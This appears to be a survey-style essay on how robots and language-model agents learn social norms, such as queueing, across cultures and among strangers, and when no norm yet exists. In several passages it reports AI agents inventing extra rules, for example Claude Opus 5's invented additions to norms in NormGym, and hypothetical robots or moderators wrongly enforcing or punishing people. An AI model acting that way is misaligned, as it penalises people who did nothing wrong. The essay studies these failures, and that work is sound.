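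The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For each combination of behaviour and situation, Eriksson and colleagues correlated the models' estimates with the survey results across societies. The average correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking, possibly because people write more about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. Queueing is probably closer to talking in this respect.

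By contrast, the models were much better at predicting which behaviour suits which situation within a society. Eriksson and colleagues also cite a study in which language models estimated American norms more accurately than most human participants. A text prior may therefore capture that people should be quieter in a library than at a party, but not how much quieter they should be in one country than in another.

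Prompting models in the local language helped a little. Models' answers varied less across societies than people's did, and in a test with 16 societies, using the local language closed between 22% and 69% of that gap, depending on the model. But the added variation didn't consistently match the real differences between societies. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the differences between their answers in either English or Arabic. Testing only in English can still miss some of what a model has learned, and *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) instead pairs each of ten countries with a local language.

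The survey is an imperfect standard because about 70% of the respondents in a typical society were students and the samples weren't nationally representative. However, asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its match with their answers.

### Whose norms a model uses by default

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the same behaviour without naming a society. For three of the four models, these default answers were closest to the ones they gave for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States came second. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest. However, the default answers weren't especially close to Americans' own survey answers. When the default answers were compared with the survey, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest out of 90 societies. The default answers seem to reflect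 how the models represent American norms rather than the norms Americans hold.

Smaller priors can be even narrower, like the classifier trained on the American comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*. If a designer doesn't specify whose norms a robot should follow, the norms it follows at present are likely to be closer to American norms than to those of most other places.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a norm that applies everywhere as a local custom. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 975 norms they classed as universal, such as the ban on torture, and 2,348 specific to one of 49 countries, such as not standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. They tested whether 21 language models could tell the two kinds apart.

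When the models labelled norms one at a time, they called at most 7.6% of the local norms universal, but between 0.2% and 70% of the universal norms local, depending on the model. The pattern reversed when the researchers asked about one country at a time. The models then rarely tied a universal norm to a particular country, but some attributed about a third of the local norms to the wrong country. A designer who tests a model with only one type of question could therefore misjudge which mistake it tends to make.

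Labelling norms correctly also didn't ensure good advice. Liang and colleagues had the models assess statements that misstated a norm's scope. Six models that had labelled at least 97% of the norms correctly still accepted the false statement or gave other wrong guidance in 40% to 42% of cases. Across all 21 models, labelling accuracy was practically uncorrelated with the rate of bad answers (r = 0.09).

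For 19 of the 21 models, the rate of bad answers was highest on statements that presented a universal norm as local. Some of these answers may be less bad than they seem, since a norm that holds everywhere also holds in the country named. GPT-5.5 wrote all the statements and judged all the answers, but using two other judges barely changed the models' ranking.

### One model or several

Rajesh Rao, the senior author of the *Overcooked* study, told the University of Washington that a company could fine-tune a model on a specific culture's values before deploying it there. Having one model per culture avoids forcing a single reward on groups with different norms, and people can inspect each group's reward separately. But every culture needs its own data, even for the norms it shares with all the others. Somebody also has to decide where one culture ends and the next begins, and a single shop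 in a large city may serve customers from many cultures.

A model trained on one community can also learn that community's prejudices. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest filters to block discriminatory or illegal behaviour. These filters would apply regardless of the local data, so even this proposal needs some norms that aren't learned from observing the community.

One could instead train a single model on everyone's data and give it the culture as part of the context. It could then learn what most places have in common, and a country with few recordings would benefit from the other countries' data. Language models already work roughly like this when a prompt names a country, but Eriksson's results show that they respond weakly. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025), which studies curiosity rather than norms, suggests that heavy instruction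 tuning may be one reason, because it can push models towards Western defaults and make them less sensitive to local cues. *NormAd* suggests a better use of the same design, giving the model the local rule instead of the country's name. Rao and colleagues propose letting users specify their own norms. Supplying the rule makes the model's task easier, but someone still has to know it.

A third possibility is for the robot to carry a shared core of norms everywhere, such as not hurting people, and learn the rest locally. Deciding what belongs in the core is difficult. Liang and colleagues had three people review each proposed label and kept the norm only if at least two agreed with the label, which removed almost a quarter of the 4,345 candidates. About two-thirds of the universal norms they kept came from safety and ethics benchmarks. Their sources included ETHICS, whose everyday scenarios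 mostly reflect American and British life. They also recognise that people can reasonably disagree about where the boundary between universal and local norms lies.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, propose a more precise way to separate what people share from what they don't. They assume that people in a society largely agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters. Their method learns one reward for each value from people's comparisons, together with a set of weights for each group. The reward for group l is

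R_l(s, a) = w_1 · R_1(s, a) + … + w_m · R_m(s, a),

where R_1 to R_m measure how well an action serves each of m values, and w_1 to w_m are the group's weights, which add up to 1. For example, suppose letting an elderly latecomer go first scores −1 for respecting the order of arrival and 1 for care. A group that gives care a weight of 0.8 rates this at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a group that gives it 0.3 rates it at 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If a designer already knows what respect for order and care look like, learning a new group's norm only requires estimating the weights.

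However, weights can't express every cultural difference. Customers in one shop may stand in line, while those in another ask who is last when they arrive. Both groups may care equally about the order of arrival, but they keep track of it differently, so pushing in looks different in each shop. This breaks the assumption that everyone agrees on what respecting the order means in practice. A shared core would need to be as abstract as "serve people in the order they arrived", with local data to show how people signal that they are waiting.

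The shared core seems the most practical choice for the shop robot, as long as it contains only a few prohibitions. These would restrain the robot while it learns local norms from the people around it. A robot sent to a new country with only a country label would have to rely on the knowledge that current models are worst at.

### Disagreement within a culture

In all of these designs, averaging can hide disagreement. Suppose a shop's customers are split evenly between the two groups in the example above. Their average weight on care is 0.55, which gives letting the latecomer go first a score of 0.1. That score looks like mild approval, a view that no customer in the example holds. The robot will let her through every time, although half of the people waiting object.

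The data sets that models learn from often omit such disagreement. Rao and colleagues concede that the Cultural Atlas captures only the dominant narrative in each country, leaving out variation between regions and social classes. Liang and colleagues warn that labels for a whole culture can reinforce stereotypes. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) argues more broadly that language researchers often define culture inconsistently and too simply by the standards of anthropology.

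Averages are particularly risky when a robot applies them to individuals. In the *Overcooked* study, ethnicity explained about 4% of the variation in sharing, so it is a poor predictor of any one person's behavior. A robot that adjusted its helpfulness to its guess about each customer's ethnicity would discriminate between customers on almost no evidence.

A defender of learning norms from groups can reply that a norm isn't an average of people's preferences. Customers who hate queueing still know that others expect them to queue, so customers may agree completely about what the norm is even if they disagree about whether it is good. This is a good reason to ask people what others in the shop expect, as well as what they themselves would like or usually do. Asking about expectations works less well for generosity, where people may have no shared expectation about how much to give.

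Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues group people by their stated preferences rather than by fixed cultural labels, so customers from different countries can be in the same group even when members of one family are not. Their method favours groups that represent their members accurately and differ clearly from one another. This would reveal the disagreement over the elderly latecomer, but the robot would still have to decide what to do when people from both groups are in the same queue.

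## Norm-following agents among unfamiliar agents

If a robot stands in line while half of the customers walk straight to the counter, it may never reach the front. The other people in a shop are part of the robot's environment, so customers with different customs can change the consequences of its actions even if the floor plan stays the same.

### Other agents as part of the dynamics

From the robot's point of view, the dynamics are

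T_robot(s′|s, a) = Σ π_others(b|s) · T(s′|s, a, b),

where b is a combination of actions by everyone else, π_others(b|s) is the probability of that combination, and the sum runs over all combinations. T covers the physical side, such as how fast the robot brakes. New customers leave T alone but change π_others, and therefore T_robot.

Suppose cutting in saves the robot time worth 3 points, but customers send it to the back with probability q, in which case it loses 6 points. Cutting in is worth 3 − 6q points on average. In a strict shop where q is 0.9, that is −2.4, so even a robot with no norm objective learns to queue. Among strangers who send back only one queue-jumper in five, cutting in is worth 1.8, so the same robot cuts in. It seemed well behaved in the first shop only because the customers there enforced the norm.

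A robot with a norm reward of −5 for cutting in would queue in both shops. But if the strangers don't queue or expect others to, they will keep walking past the robot, and it will give up its task reward without meeting anyone's expectations.

The robot can do more harm if it also enforces its norm. If it beeps at anyone who approaches the counter without standing in line, then in the shop where customers ask who is last and sit down, it will beep at each of them when they get up for their turn. It would be punishing people for following their own norm, and other robots that learn from the beeps may also adopt the rule about standing in line.

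### Learning from public sanctions

A group's sanctions are direct evidence of what it objects to. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) introduces agents that learn from this evidence. In the paper's games, an agent can zap a nearby agent with a beam. All agents can access a record of every zap, which counts as disapproval, and of every time an agent could have zapped another but didn't, which counts as approval. Each agent trains its own classifier on this record to predict, from an image of the scene, whether the group would disapprove.

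When the agent zaps someone, it gains α points if the classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 0.5 or more, and loses β points otherwise. Agents therefore learn to punish what their group punishes. They also learn to comply, because a zap freezes its target for 25 steps, and a second zap soon afterwards makes the target lose 10 points.

In one game, the agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time away from eating, so each agent does better when the others plant. With the classifier, the leading colour's share rose above 50% on average over 20 runs, and the group got more reward even after subtracting the reward lost to punishments.

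Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred to red or green. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish those who don't plant, the classifiers learn this pattern and the group has trouble switching away from it, so groups with the same rewards in the same game can end up with different norms. An agent from a blue group that joined a red one would probably earn its extra reward for zapping agents that plant red. This is a prediction from the design, since the experiments measured each group with the members it had trained with.

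An agent that joins an unfamiliar group couldn't correct its classifier of what the group punishes, because Vinitsky and colleagues froze every classifier after 50 million steps. When they let the classifiers keep learning in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's return rose early and then fell. They suggest that once punishment has stopped a behaviour, the record contains no new examples of it, so the classifier may stop predicting that the group disapproves. Freezing avoids this problem but also prevents the agent from learning a new group's norm. Vinitsky and colleagues hope that records of sanctions will help agents adapt to local customs, such as how people drive in different cities, but an agent with a frozen classifier would have to train a new one when it arrives.

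A shop is also unlikely to have a complete public record of sanctions. In the pollution game, agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than agents with the full record. The method assumes that everyone knows which events are sanctions, but drivers honk to warn people as well as to scold them, and agents in these games also zap rivals to get at food. If a shop's customers show disapproval by going quiet, a robot that treats the absence of complaints as approval will wrongly learn that every action is allowed.

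### Silly rules

A newcomer also needs to find out whether a group enforces its norms. If shoppers rarely jump the queue, the robot may spend days in the shop without seeing anyone object. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that *silly rules*, which have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, can help. For example, the regulars might insist that people stack their baskets with the handles facing left. Customers would often get this wrong and others would correct them, so a newcomer would soon see that people in the shop enforce rules.

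Suppose people in a strict shop object to 80% of violations and people in a lax shop object to 20%. Each objection the robot sees multiplies the odds that the shop is strict by four, so three objections turn even odds into 64 to 1. If someone stacks a basket wrongly every hour but pushes into the queue only once a day, the robot could learn from the baskets in about three hours what it would take about three days to learn from the queue.

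Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield found that silly rules make a system of norms more robust when something shakes people's confidence in it. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) reports that, in their simulation, groups retained their members better after such a shock if they had silly rules that were easy to follow. The paper extends the idea to reinforcement learning agents and reports that silly rules help them learn to enforce and comply with norms. Vinitsky and colleagues note that, in related work, Raphael Köster and others hand-wrote the classifier for what the group disapproved of, so their agents didn't have to discover it.

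The robot can learn from the basket rule that people here enforce norms, but not what their other norms are. Even the inference that they enforce norms assumes that people who correct others about baskets would also object to queue-jumping. Silly rules are also arbitrary, so knowledge of other shops doesn't help the robot predict them. A robot that follows only norms whose purpose it understands would ignore the basket rule, and the regulars might then doubt that it would respect the queue.

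### Inferring a shared set of rules

In some cases, a newcomer can learn norms without seeing any sanctions. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan designed agents that assume everyone else follows one shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. If someone passes up an easy gain, a norm may be the reason. After each observed action a, the agent updates its belief in a possible norm ν by Bayes' rule:

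P(ν|a) ∝ P(a|ν) · P(ν).

Suppose a shopper who could slip into a gap waits 95% of the time if there is a queue norm and 30% of the time if there isn't. A robot that starts out 5% sure of the norm will be 63% sure after seeing three shoppers wait, and 94% sure after five.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated world with apple orchards and a river that needs cleaning. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as a duty for cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer had to pick these norms out of 68 candidates. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn from sanctions by trial and error take millions of steps. But the newcomer had a large advantage because its list of candidates already contained the right norms in suitable terms.

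By the end, newcomers had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms they believed in were real, or about four of roughly 13. Some of the false norms overlapped with real ones, and others came from coincidences. For example, regular cleaning kept the river from becoming very dirty, so newcomers concluded that nobody was allowed to move when it was more than 55% polluted. They also tended to miss the farmers' duty to pay the cleaners, because farmers often failed to pay when they had to chase a cleaner to do it.

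An agent that moves to another group needs to be able to give up its old norms. The experienced agents assigned their norms a probability of 1, which Bayes' rule can never lower. With the figures above, a robot that starts only 99% sure of the queue norm would be less than 4% sure after seeing three shoppers step into the gap.

The assumption that everyone shares the same norms fails in a mixed queue. If half of the shoppers wait and half don't, each pair of observations, one of a shopper who waits and one of a shopper who doesn't, reduces the odds of a queue norm by more than three quarters. The robot will soon conclude that there is no queue norm, although half of the people around it follow one.

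High turnover can also erase a group's norms. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan kept replacing the six agents with novices. The group kept a prohibition on picking apples where few were left, even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but forgot its obligations even when agents lived for 600. Everyone followed the prohibition, so a novice had five others to learn from, while each obligation applied only to the two agents in a particular role. A shop that brings in many robots at once could similarly lose the customs it wants them to learn.

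### NormGym

Agents often do well with the partners they trained with, so researchers also test them with strangers. DeepMind designed Melting Pot, the collection of games behind the berry game and the orchard world, to test agents with unfamiliar co-players. The Concordia contest did something similar for agents built on language models. In their comparison of benchmarks, Li and colleagues classify Melting Pot as a multi-agent test that doesn't use arbitrary rules or social sanctions, both of which *NormGym* has.

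The 50 norms are arbitrary, so a language model can't simply recall them from its training text. One requires everyone to leave by the left door, and others require agents to move only on even-numbered turns, queue in an L shape, or fill the seats from left to right. The newcomer shares the café with five to nine scripted agents, at least one of which ignores the norm. When an agent breaks the norm, a red cross marks that agent for one step. A language model updates a written belief about the norm at each of the 200 learning steps, then takes the latest version into the tests and can't revise it there. In each test, the shortest route breaks the norm, so an agent can't comply by luck.

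The table shows how often each agent finished its task without a violation. The figures for the four types of norm come from the café.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Queueing | Allocation | All, café | All, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
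| Better DQN | 44.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.1% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person for each norm | 100.0% | 100.0% | 88.0% | 67.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The DQN practiced each norm for a million steps, 5,000 times as many as the language models, so a lack of experience in the café can't explain why it did worse. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each norm, and Li and colleagues kept only the best result. The human figures therefore show that people can solve the tasks, but a typical person may do much worse than 88%.

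Language models' beliefs about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it had to stay away from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but dropped the belief only after it received a penalty for one of its own moves. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties. By contrast, most people said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

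When an agent learns norms by violating them, the community bears the consequences of each violation. This may be tolerable when the agent is learning how people queue, but a care robot shouldn't have to enter a patient's room uninvited to learn that it needs permission. Poor learners also delayed the scripted agents in reaching their goals and caused them to earn less.

Li and colleagues also tried to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to be a better newcomer. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which came from the same four types. Before training, it never finished a task without a violation. After training both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' moves, it did so in 7 of 51 episodes (13.7%), the best result. Training on actions alone reached 2.0%. Even after training, the model hardly changed its beliefs in response to what other agents did.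 A larger model might benefit more, but this experiment gives little reason to think that practice on some norms teaches a model how to learn others.

### Copying habits along with norms

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a small language model in a community where two other models discussed exam questions. The two shared their reasoning with the newcomer only if its messages followed a hidden norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Otherwise they answered "No response." A newcomer that could only look back at its last ten debates rarely followed the norm, even with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. Adding components that rewrote its messages to match the norm helped a lot, but how much depended on the type of norm and the model the component used.

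The researchers then gave the community some habits that it didn't enforce. In one case, the norm was to include a certain symbol, and the members also used a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomers that followed the norm best also copied the most habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. Comparing answered messages with unanswered ones reduced the copying but didn't stop it. Newcomers kept copying even when Wynn and colleagues penalised them for it.

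*NormGym* seems to give a more favourable result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had always followed and gave every scripted agent an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after each move. The model still had a perfect score on six norms and did worse on two. However, the test counted only finished tasks and violations, so the model could copy a harmless habit without losing points. The models' written beliefs show more of the problem, as 43% of the rules that Claude Opus 5 wrote down were invented additions to the norm.

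A newcomer that mistakenly infers a rule may only take an unnecessary detour to comply with it, but a newcomer that also enforces norms will punish people who did nothing wrong. For example, if all the regulars in a shop happen to carry green bags, a robot that treats the color as part of the norm might beep at the first customer with a red one. Newcomers in *NormGym* can only move or wait, so the benchmark doesn't measure this harm.

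### A stranger at a crossing

Some encounters are too short for an agent to learn anything about a stranger. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, two people controlled a pedestrian and a vehicle that reached a crossing at about the same time. Each tried to pass first without a collision, and a round lasted about six seconds. The paper derives three principles of good coordination from 3,456 rounds played by 96 people. It should become clear early who will go first. One side should press ahead while the other yields. The side with the better starting position, or with less to lose from a collision, should usually go first.

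They wrote these principles into a prompt for the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and trained a small, fast network to imitate its decisions. When this network played with a person, their combined score was nearly four times as high as with a network based on a prompt without the principles, and 43% higher than when two people played each other. The human partners also scored more with this network than with any other.

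Networks that only imitated people did worse than this in simulated matches between agents. The one trained only on the most successful rounds did worst of the imitators, perhaps because its training data contained no examples of people recovering from a bad start. Agents also played against copies of themselves in these matches, and they scored lower without the third principle, since two identical agents need some difference in their situations to decide who yields. An agent that does well with people may therefore do badly when it meets a copy of itself, which will happen often once a company sells many of the same robot.

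These principles helped with partners whose habits the network hadn't had time to learn, but they came from the same game that the researchers used for the test. The prompt included a numerical uncertainty limit fitted to that game. The participants came from a single study at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the results don't show whether the principles hold where drivers and pedestrians have different expectations of each other.

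### Carrying a norm or learning a new one

Claude Opus 5's results suggest that a norm the agent has written down can still work in a new layout, but it may not apply in a new community. In one *NormGym* community, everyone must leave by the left door, and in another, nobody may. An agent that follows the first community's norm in the second will break the rule every time it leaves, even if it learned the norm perfectly. When communities differ, the ability to learn norms transfers better than the norms themselves. An agent that starts again has a fair chance of success, since Claude Opus 5 succeeded in more than half of the café episodes across 50 norms it could not have known.

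Agents are still unreliable at learning norms among unfamiliar agents. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on access norms and badly on queues, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never succeeded with a procedure norm. When the norm stays the same, keeping it works much better than learning it again. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when it was given the norm as when it had to work it out, and it didn't have to break the norm to learn it. Real communities share many norms, such as not hitting people, so a benchmark of arbitrary norms exaggerates how much a newcomer has to relearn. To measure the trade-off between keeping and relearning norms directly, researchers could move an agent from one *NormGym* community to another and vary how many norms they share.

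Until then, a sensible robot would arrive treating its old norms as beliefs it can revise, but it would need very strong evidence to give up prohibitions that protect people. It should be slower to enforce its norms than to follow them. If it fails to object to a violation, the regulars still can, but if it objects wrongly, it punishes someone for behaving well and adds a false example to any record that other agents learn from.

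A robot can't leave enforcement to others forever, though. In the example at the start of this section, cutting in line is worthwhile once customers send back fewer than half of the queue-jumpers. If silent robots replace enough of the people who used to object, the share sent back could fall below half even in a strict shop. A robot can test whether it is ready to enforce the local norm by predicting, each time someone approaches the counter, whether the regulars will object. It should stay quiet until its predictions are nearly always right.

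## Situations for which no norm yet exists

A robot can predict whether the regulars will object only if they tend to react alike. The first time a customer sends the robot to hold her place in the queue, some regulars may grumble, others may see nothing wrong, and each group may be surprised by the other's reaction. The robot can't predict what the regulars expect because they haven't yet formed a shared expectation.

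### Missing data and missing norms

The recordings of quiet mornings also left out the gap at the bend in the queue, but a norm already covers that gap. If the designer showed 100 regulars a picture of it, perhaps 95 would say that standing there is pushing in, and nearly all would expect the others to agree. A few answers are therefore enough to repair the data.

If the designer asks 100 regulars about the robot that holds a place, perhaps half approve, half object, and most have no idea what the others think. Collecting 10,000 answers instead of 100 would cut the margin of error on the share who approve from about 10 percentage points to about 1, but it wouldn't give people a shared expectation.

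This is another reason to ask about people's expectations as well as their opinions. If 80 people approve but few of them expect others to approve, the shop has a popular opinion that could become a norm. If two groups each know what their own members expect, the shop has two conflicting norms to deal with.

A situation can lack a norm even when nobody has forbidden what someone is doing, because a permission is a norm only if people share it. Wynn and colleagues describe communities as classifying almost every behaviour as acceptable or not, and they count the freedom to choose one's own books as a norm, just like a ban on blasphemous ones. No such shared permission exists yet on the first day of the robot that holds a place. Nobody objects to it because nobody has seen one before, so this silence doesn't show that people permit it.

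### Policy vacuums and ontological crises

The philosopher James Moor (1985) argued in *What Is Computer Ethics?* that computers give people new choices for which policies are missing or inadequate, a gap he called a *policy vacuum*. A new machine doesn't always create one. For example, the ordinary rule against theft already covers stealing an office computer.

Moor thought a policy vacuum often comes with a *conceptual vacuum*, in which people don't know how to describe the situation. For example, American television networks used computers to project the winner of a presidential election while polls were still open in more than half of the states. People had been asking how well computers count votes, but now they also had to ask what makes an election fair.

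Artificial agents can have a similar problem with their goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to the states or objects in its model of the world (its ontology). If the agent adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent might have to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it has to work out what its goal now means.

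De Blanc's solution is to translate the goal. For each state s in the new model, a function φ gives the probability φ(t|s) that s corresponds to state t in the old one. The new goal is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t|s) · U_old(t),

where U is the value of a state and the sum runs over all old states. A search program chooses φ and a translation in the other direction so that each model predicts the other's movements and observations as closely as possible.

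He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent first believes that the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. The best translation matched the new right end with the old one, so the agent still went there. But the translation split the new middle position almost evenly between the second and third old positions, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496.

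This ambiguity did no harm because the goal didn't involve the middle. If the goal had been to stand at the second position, the formula would have given the new middle position a value of about 0.5. That number depends on the structure of the two models, and we can't infer from it whether the person who set the goal would be satisfied. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

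Some AI safety researchers use the term *model splintering* for the general problem of moving to a more detailed model in which an old concept breaks into several. A reward splinters if there are several natural ways to carry it over to the new model, and these agree on every old case but disagree on new ones.

A learned norm objective can fail in a new situation that people's own norm still covers. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of an AI moderator on an online forum that prohibits slurs. Members of a minority start using one of these words for themselves with pride, and the moderator bans them for it. If the forum's members agree that this use is fine, the moderator only lacks data. A norm is missing when people's own concept doesn't settle the case either.

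### A camera that remembers

The shop robot needs a camera to avoid hitting trolleys. Its owner realises that the stored images could also show who came in on Tuesday and what they looked at. *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, which builds on Moor's idea, lists a greater capacity to track people without their knowledge among the possibilities that need moral evaluation.

Before such cameras existed, shoppers accepted that a shop assistant might notice what they bought. The assistant saw only what was in the open, the shopper could tell who was looking, and the assistant soon forgot most of it. These three features usually went together, so people rarely had to decide which one made being seen acceptable.

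| Situation | In the open | Shopper can tell who sees it | Soon forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant notices what a shopper buys | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant secretly searches a shopper's bag and keeps a list | No | No | No |
| Robot stores images of every visit for years | Yes | No | No |

A norm model trained on cases like the first two could rely on any of the three features. It will allow the robot to store the images if it relies on the first feature, but not if it relies on either of the others.

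This case resembles that of the model that learned to use the wall instead of the queue. But shoppers knew the wall was irrelevant, so new clips could correct that mistake. With the images, shoppers may disagree about which feature matters, or may never have thought about it. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity can't settle the question either, because it relies on the norms of the setting, which don't yet cover this case.

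Asking about more specific cases can narrow the disagreement. Shoppers may all agree that the robot can use its images to steer and that the owner must not sell them to a newspaper, but have no settled expectation about whether the shop can keep the images for a week to study which aisles get crowded. The designer can then learn the first two answers in the usual way and treat only the third case as a missing norm.

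### What a norm prior returns

A norm prior will score both "he pushed in front of three people", which an existing norm covers, and "the robot kept a record of every customer's visits", which no norm covers yet. Suppose it gives the second sentence a 70% chance of being acceptable. That score is an extrapolation from what people have written about shop assistants, diaries and security cameras. If a norm existed, the designer could check such scores by testing whether people accept about 70% of the actions that receive them. Without one, there is no fact about people's expectations to check the score against.

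The designer could treat the score as a forecast of the norm that people will eventually adopt, and check it years later. But the robot's behaviour may influence the result. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. If the robots in all of a chain's shops save images because a prior rates this as acceptable, customers may come to accept it as normal, and the forecast would then be correct partly because the robots acted on it.

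Agreement among several models adds little, because the models learned from much of the same text. If the errors of k models all have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models. With ten models and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. This formula also assumes that there is a correct answer for the models to miss. If people have no shared expectation, even ten independent models can't discover one.

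If the models give the same answer, that answer at least seems a natural extension of what people wrote about earlier cases. The designer can reasonably propose it to the shop's customers, who may have learned from the same precedents, but still has to ask whether they accept it.

### Extending an old norm by analogy

The designer could tell the robot to treat the new case like the most similar old one. This works well in an example from Leibo and colleagues, in which a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put lost phones aside. Researchers once thought such common-sense constraints would be hard to specify in a reward function. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model can already make this distinction, so the designer can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

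That instruction works because janitors have dealt with wrappers and phones for years. A shop robot told to behave like a human assistant might conclude that it may look at customers and remember them. But people don't mind being seen by assistants partly because assistants forget most of what they see, and the robot would remember much more.

The main objection to analogy is that several old cases may fit equally well. Moor illustrates this with the question of how to protect computer programs. If a program is like an idea, nobody owns it. If it is the expression of an idea, copyright traditionally protects it, and if it is a process, patents do. He adds that the choice of concept affects what the facts are, such as whether two programs count as the same.

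Similarly, the robot's images could count as its memory or as a file on each customer. People are allowed to remember what they see, but compiling files on strangers is more suspect, so the choice of analogy largely decides whether the images seem acceptable. The purpose of the old norm can help the designer choose, unless people also disagree about which purpose matters.

### Rules that everyone could accept

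The robot could use universalization instead of looking for a similar case. It would ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do what it is considering, as people may ask about queue-jumping. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tested universalization in situations where no rule existed.

In their main story, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three people start using it, nothing bad will happen, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John wants to use the hook. His community has no rule against it, and he knows that nobody else will use it, so he would do no harm.

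When the other holidaymakers had no interest in the hook, 76% of participants thought John could use it. When all the others would have liked to use it but held back to protect the fish, only 44% thought so. John's act has the same consequences in both versions, so a theory that considers only those consequences can't explain the difference. In another experiment, everyone wanted the extra fish but had a personal commitment to traditional methods, and 51% of participants accepted John's use of the hook when widespread use would destroy the fish, compared with 93% when it would do no damage.

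Levine and colleagues model the probability that someone accepts the act as

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ · (U(0) − U(n)) + β)).

Here n is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, and U(n) is how well things go overall if n people act. The constant τ sets how strongly the consequences count, and β represents a general tendency to accept or reject. If n included everyone instead of only interested people, the formula would imply that becoming a dentist is wrong, since society would collapse if everyone became one.

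Suppose a street has 20 shops with robots. If one shop stores images, the overall benefit is 1 point. If all 20 do, anyone who buys the images can track a person all day, and the overall benefit is −1. With U(0) = 0, τ = 1 and β = 0, the model gives a 73% chance of acceptance if only one shop is interested and 27% if all 20 are. The chance is still 27% if the other 19 interested shops have promised not to store anything.

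This reasoning produces a rule without a precedent, but many people don't seem to use it. In a later experiment, participants judged the fishing story several times, with a different number of interested people each time. 55% always accepted John's act and 18% never did. Only the remaining 27% changed their answer, mostly around the number at which the fish would be in danger. The researchers excluded half of their recruits because they failed control questions, so the percentages may not hold for people in general.

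As with excuses for jumping the queue, the answer depends on how the robot describes the act, a difficulty Levine and colleagues recognise. If every shop stored images, it might be harmful to keep them for years but not for an hour. The formula also requires a number for how bad it is to be tracked. Everyone at the lake can see that losing the fish is bad, but people may disagree about how harmful tracking is, which could be why they have no norm for it.

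Contractualism is the view that rules should be ones everyone could agree to. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* classifies universalization and virtual bargaining as forms of contractualist reasoning. In virtual bargaining, people imagine what they would agree to if they negotiated. *Full-Stack Alignment* suggests using computational models of contractualist reasoning to build agents that understand norms. For example, the shop robot might imagine the owner and the customers agreeing that it can keep images for a day in return for shorter queues.

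However, nobody has agreed to this bargain, and its imagined outcome depends on what would happen if the talks failed. If the shop may store images without an agreement, it has little reason to make concessions, but if it may not, the customers can ask for a lot. Choosing between these starting points requires the norm that is missing.

### Abstaining and asking

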